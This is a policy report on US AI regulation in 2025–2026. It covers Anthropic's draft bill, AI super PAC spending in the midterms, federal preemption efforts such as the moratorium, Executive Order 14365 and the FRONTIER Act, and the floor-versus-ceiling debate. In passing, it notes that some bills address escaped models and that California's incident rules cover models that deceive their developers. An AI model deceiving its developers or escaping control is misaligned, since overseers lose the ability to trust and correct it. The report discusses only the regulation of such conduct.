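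Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced that July. Hashim preferred the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, but found it weaker overall. It would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or minimum standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

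Involving a court would have provided a check on arbitrary government decisions. According to ARI, the Trump administration was already regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria. But that check did not require weak standards for evaluators, and the draft would have denied the Commerce Department the power to strengthen them later.

The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois but left child safety and civil rights laws in place. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. AB 1, filed less than two months later, would give a California agency the power to suspend models on those grounds.

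Anthropic said it would revise the draft after several days of criticism. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the criticism as putting the company on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough". Safety advocates had welcomed Anthropic as an ally on SB 53, but its support for that bill did not commit it to supporting later ones.

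### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs focus on AI. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, favours lighter regulation. Public First began a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

The AI super PAC Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to a Federal Election Commission filing reported by NOTUS. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million more in early 2026.

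*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of official filings for The Intercept, reports that Public First's donors included Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not be used for elections. Executives and investors from rival AI companies were therefore funding campaigns on opposite sides of the argument about regulation.

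| Money | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network: raised | $80.8 million | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future's network: spent | $37.6 million | Citation Needed |
| Both networks: spent in the primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Both networks: spent for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million | Sledge |

The first two figures come from a tracker that uses election filings. The amount raised may count a $5 million transfer between affiliated groups twice. Leading the Future has claimed a larger total, over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total included affiliated groups such as Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

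White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, $170 million of it from cryptocurrency. That leaves about $80 million for the AI groups on both sides. These figures exclude lobbying. Companies report their total federal lobbying costs each quarter and list the bills they worked on, but do not break down the costs by bill, so the reports cannot show how much they spent opposing a particular AI bill.

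### Did money defeat Alex Bores?

Assemblymember Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his candidacy, 42% of their combined primary spending. Another state legislator, Micah Lasher, won the crowded race (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026).

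Bores's loss is weak evidence that the money defeated him. Groups on both sides spent heavily, Lasher was a strong candidate, and voters had many other reasons for their choice. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had an obvious reason to look for a benefit in losing, but few state legislators' bills have ever received so much advertising.

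Even if money did not decide this race, it could still deter other legislators from writing AI safety bills. A legislator who hopes to run for Congress might see what happened to Bores and choose another subject. The donors had a recent model, Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against critics in 2024. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. White says much of such a group's influence comes from lawmakers' fear of it, so its record of winning matters.

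The November results made the threat less convincing. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White reports that most of the cryptocurrency and AI money in competitive races backed losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the AI super PACs' largest general-election bet, in that state, also failed, and that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First was not a neutral judge. It may also have done well in the primaries, where Bores was its only loss in 11 races by mid-2026, partly because it chose likely winners.

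Legislators' later actions are a better test of deterrence than one election. Illinois enacted its audit law two weeks after the primary, but its legislature had acted before the result. The California bills filed in December are better evidence, because their sponsors knew what had happened to Bores and still proposed more than his RAISE Act had contained. They may have felt safer, though, because their state seats attract far less national money. A drop in federal bills, or in bills from state legislators planning to run for Congress, would be stronger evidence of deterrence.

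### Does opposition end bills or shrink them?

Newsom vetoed three prominent AI bills that had organised sponsors: SB 1047, AB 1064 on chatbots and SB 7 on automated firing. The following year, supporters introduced a new version of each that dropped something he or the industry had objected to, and he signed all three. At least in California, opposition to a well-supported bill has tended to produce a more modest law.

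These three bills are not typical, because all had passed both chambers and their supporters could pay people to keep working on them. Opponents probably stop many more bills in committee, where a chair who has heard their objections does not call a vote. Such a bill leaves little trace, and without a sponsor it may have nobody to revive it. The effect of opposition therefore depends partly on who supports the bill, and the best-known cases make opposition look weaker than it is.

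Concessions can also be temporary. Opponents got audits removed from SB 53, but Illinois required them the next year, and AB 1 would go further. The industry mainly gained time, since the Illinois audits begin two years later than SB 1047's would have. Leading models are out of date within months, so two years without a mandatory audit covers several generations of models.

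## Does the absence of a federal law keep state bills coming?

The lack of a federal AI law leaves state legislators free to act and gives them a reason to. It cannot explain why some states pass AI bills while others drop them, because no state is covered by such a law. Federal threats to override state rules have not stopped legislators from filing bills, but they may have helped stop some from passing, mostly in Republican-controlled states.

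### Two claims about Congress

State legislators often say that they regulate AI because Congress will not, and they have grounds for saying so. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Members of Congress had introduced five major chatbot bills by about June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but California and New York already had chatbot laws.

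The opposing claim is that fear of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, holds states back. A legislator has less reason to fight for a law that Congress might override within a year. A Speaker who dislikes a bill can also tell its supporters to wait for federal action.

If the absence of a federal law keeps state bills coming, they should become rarer on a subject once Congress legislates on it. Deepfakes offer a small test. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, but California passed more measures on sexual deepfakes that October and again in September 2026. The federal act left state laws in place, so California legislators could keep adding to theirs. One subject is thin evidence, but it suggests that a federal law does not by itself end state bills.

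If the second claim is right, states should introduce fewer AI safety bills as the threat of federal preemption grows. That threat has grown on several occasions since 2025 because attempts to override state AI laws, like the bills themselves, keep returning.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their version of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use. Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws it would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules on self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

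Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority but which cannot include matters unrelated to the budget. According to the Cato Institute, the House wording broke that rule, so Senator Ted Cruz looked for a way around it. He also softened the proposal to win over colleagues, cutting the moratorium from ten years to five. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, on a motion by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

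The Senate was less hostile to preemption than that vote suggests. Blackburn objected that the moratorium blocked state laws without replacing them. Until Congress passed its own rules on children's safety and privacy, she argued, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their children". She later drafted her own national AI framework. Senate Majority Leader John Thune also voted to remove the moratorium, but by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would override state laws.

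### From the defence bill to the executive order

Republicans tried again within five months to preempt state AI laws. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language for the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Republican leaders left preemption out of the final text in December.

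Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a federal broadband programme after they have paid to build networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the order and the federal actions that followed.

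An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but a president needs an act of Congress, or powers that Congress has granted, to create such a conflict. The order therefore relies on lawsuits and money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC has a stake in the question because it campaigns for state privacy laws, but the order's design supports Butler. It relies on a task force to sue over the laws, which would be unnecessary if the administration could cancel them.

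The White House followed with a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

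Republicans also disagree about what a national standard should contain. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the administration considers training AI on copyrighted material legal and its framework leaves the matter to the courts, while Blackburn's draft would exclude such training from fair use.

### Bipartisan drafts in Congress

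Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules to replace the state ones. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed outside organisations to assess them. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to the text quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people and companies use AI.

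According to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law, on watermarks. Civil rights, privacy and workplace laws that apply generally would remain in force.

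The word "federalize" caused some confusion. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the three frontier laws. But Roll Call found that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected the override to affect those three laws most. The draft would have kept the states' ideas in federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them, but the legislatures that wrote them could not have changed them.

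Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced the frontier parts as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a cosponsor as saying that coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development, the same kind of test later proposed in California's AB 1. The override was also narrower than before. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

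The narrower clause won over at least one opponent, the consumer group Public Knowledge. It had opposed the June draft because it considered the override too broad, but according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, it now called the bill the best proposal so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption, and also to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

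In the Senate, Thune and Cruz negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their plan would have gone further than the House bill by imposing a duty of care on developers and letting the government block unsafe models, though companies could contest a block in court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. On September 14, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the senators had published no text. Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

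| Attempt | State laws affected | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years and later five | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | Enforcement of state AI laws | Left out of the final bill |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly; threatens lawsuits and loss of funds | Not replaced by any statute |
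| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Laws that conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Rules on model development, for three years | Frontier parts became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New developer duties in three areas | Not passed; sponsor rewriting the override |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws, to an unpublished extent | Talks stalled in September |

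LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Republican-led states after the order

The 2026 state sessions were the first to open under the executive order. In March, Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Republican-led states were failing to advance AI bills while the White House urged them to wait for a national standard.

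Florida is the clearest case, because House Speaker Danny Perez, a Republican, blocked the bills and said he preferred to let federal regulators lead. Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, had promoted limits on AI systems' use of people's names and images without consent. Another bill, HB 1395, would have required parents' consent before minors used certain chatbots, but it had sat in committee for almost two months by the last week of the session. Perez may have disliked the bills anyway and used federal regulation as an excuse, but it was the White House that gave him this excuse.

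Utah's legislature had passed nearly all the AI measures it considered in earlier years, but in 2026 it debated several bills to regulate AI and passed none of them. One, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans. Fiefia said he was not discouraged and expected the debate to resume in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. If he refiles it, federal pressure will have only delayed the proposal.

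Both states' bills included protections for children, which the White House said it would not target. Either legislators overestimated what the order threatened, or the bills died for the same reasons most bills do. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, blamed pressure on governors and speakers, "the people who occupy a choke point in politics". His group campaigns against preemption, but his account fits how most AI bills stall.

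Other Republican officials went ahead with state AI laws. Governor Mike Braun of Indiana signed a bill that limits the use of automated systems to process health claims without human review. Texas had already enacted HB 149, and its author, Giovanni Capriglione, said it was "well within the intent" of the White House's framework. Texas had no regular session in 2026, so the lack of new AI laws there is not evidence that legislators were afraid to pass them.

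### The states that legislated anyway

Six months after Trump signed the order, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and Republicans had written some of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. Illinois passed its frontier bill with almost no opposition from either party. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the federal threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Connecticut passed SB 5 after a trade group asked it to wait for a federal framework.

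The number of bills rose, while the number of laws enacted by July was lower than the year before. Federal pressure could produce this pattern if it influences governors and speakers but not the many legislators who can file bills. But the drop was small enough that the timing of a few governors' signatures could explain it.

Colorado is the best evidence that federal pressure can weaken a law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and legislators replaced it with a narrower law before any court had issued a final ruling. The Justice Department's suit contradicts an Associated Press report in June that the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court over its AI law. But Governor Polis and the bill's own sponsor had been trying to delay or narrow the act since 2025, before the order or the suits, so the litigation probably sped up a change that most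 legislators already wanted.

The threat may even have encouraged some states to act. The June federal draft closely followed California's and New York's frontier laws and the bill the Illinois legislature had just passed. A legislature that expects Congress to set a national rule has a reason to pass its own version first and show that it works.

### What happened with privacy

Americans have had a similar argument over personal data. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when hackers had taken their information. Congress repeatedly considered national versions but passed none that applied to companies generally. By 2018, all 50 states had such laws.

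Broader privacy laws, which give people rights to see, delete and limit the use of their data, followed a similar pattern. California passed one in 2018, and 19 states had one by the end of 2024, not counting Florida, whose law is narrower. The Cato Institute finds that by 2025 nearly every state had adopted some privacy or data security law that affects AI systems.

The state laws then made a federal one harder to pass. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. It would have replaced most state privacy laws, and Californians objected that the state's residents would lose protection. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, did not bring it to a floor vote. A second bipartisan attempt failed in 2024. States had legislated because Congress had not, and each new law gave that state's members of Congress a law to defend. The same pattern has begun with AI,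 since the June draft would have replaced laws in three of the largest states.

Privacy also shows that the absence of a federal law is not enough to produce new state laws. Congress still had not acted in 2025, but no state passed a new comprehensive privacy law that year, though several amended the ones they had. Legislators also need a majority, a willing governor and a text that opponents can tolerate, and most of the states with all three had already passed a law by then. Unlike privacy legislators, AI legislators also face a president who threatens to sue them.

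### A minimum or a maximum

A federal law can override state law in two ways. It can set a minimum, which lawyers call a floor, that overrides weaker state rules but allows stricter ones. It can instead set a maximum, or ceiling, that overrides both weaker and stricter rules.

The June federal draft would have given frontier developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents. New York requires a report within 72 hours, and California's AB 1 would require one within 24 hours. If the federal deadline were a minimum standard, New York could keep its deadline and California could adopt the one in AB 1. If it were a maximum standard, both states would have to accept 15 days. The federal deadline would apply either way in states with no frontier law.

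Federal laws can leave room for further state laws or block most of them. Federal rules on medical privacy set a minimum, and states have continued to add protections. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, however, overrode most state laws written specifically for commercial email. A stricter California law, due to start on the same day as the federal act, largely never took effect. States could still forbid false or deceptive messages, so their later efforts were limited to those.

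A federal maximum on frontier AI rules would probably redirect state bills in the same way. Legislators who could not require audits or reports could regulate chatbots, hiring or companies' liability instead, or they might try stronger measures. The FRONTIER Act's override, as introduced, names transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the mildest things states ask of developers. It does not clearly cover the limits on computing power in California's SB 27. Developers would argue that it does, because such limits are in effect catastrophic-risk rules, and a court would have to decide.

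The distinction between developing a model and using it would cause further disputes. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived the June draft, but one that forced a company to change how it trains or tests the model before release might not have. Most chatbot bills include both kinds of requirement, so their sponsors would have an incentive to rewrite them as rules about use.

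After the November election, Trahan changed her position. Her summary of the bill, dated November 19, calls for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand. Someone would still have to judge which law protects more, and that can be hard when each is stricter in a different way. The June draft was stricter than California's law in counting an incident as reportable even if nobody had been hurt, but it left out models that deceive their developers, which California's law includes.

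A federal maximum with an end date would also bring bills back around the time it expired. Trahan's office defended the draft's three-year limit as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". State legislators would know the date too, and could have bills ready for it.

### One national rule, for and against

Obernolte and Trahan make the case for a single national standard in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so a danger to Ohio may come from a laboratory in San Francisco. If only a few states regulate that laboratory, people elsewhere depend on laws they had no vote on. A single standard would also spare developers from having to meet dozens of different ones.

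The federal government is also better equipped to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Such testing takes specialists and sometimes secret information, which the federal government has and Michigan's legislature does not. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, up from $15 million.

Opponents object less to a national standard than to one that stops states from doing more. According to Roll Call, Carson said the June draft would turn the minimum that state laws now set into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted any national standard to protect at least as much as it preempts. Congress rarely revises technology laws, while most state legislatures meet every year and can correct a mistake at the next session. States can also try ideas that Congress later adopts.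 The Illinois legislature passed an audit requirement after two other states had dropped theirs, and the House draft released soon afterwards included a stricter version. If Congress had frozen state law in 2025, the House would have had no state audit requirement to copy.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier models than for automated decisions. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions and bind a few very large companies, which can afford to track the differences. Laws on automated decisions in hiring and lending vary much more and reach thousands of ordinary businesses. Yet the FRONTIER Act would make the frontier rules uniform and leave states free to regulate the businesses that use AI. Its sponsors would have a stronger argument if California passed AB 1 or SB 27, because companies would then face requirements there that no other state imposes.

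On the evidence so far, a federal minimum is the safer choice. It would protect people in states that have done nothing, without requiring other states to give up working laws in return for federal enforcement that has not begun. However, companies would still face more than one set of rules. A federal maximum would be easier to justify if Congress showed that it could keep its own standard up to date.

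Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Senator John Hickenlooper expects them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. In a letter released on November 19 (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he told party leaders that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI and asked for a plan from the first day, including outside evaluation of models and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement. Fifty-six is short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. State legislators who return in January will therefore not know what Congress will allow when they decide whether to file their bills.
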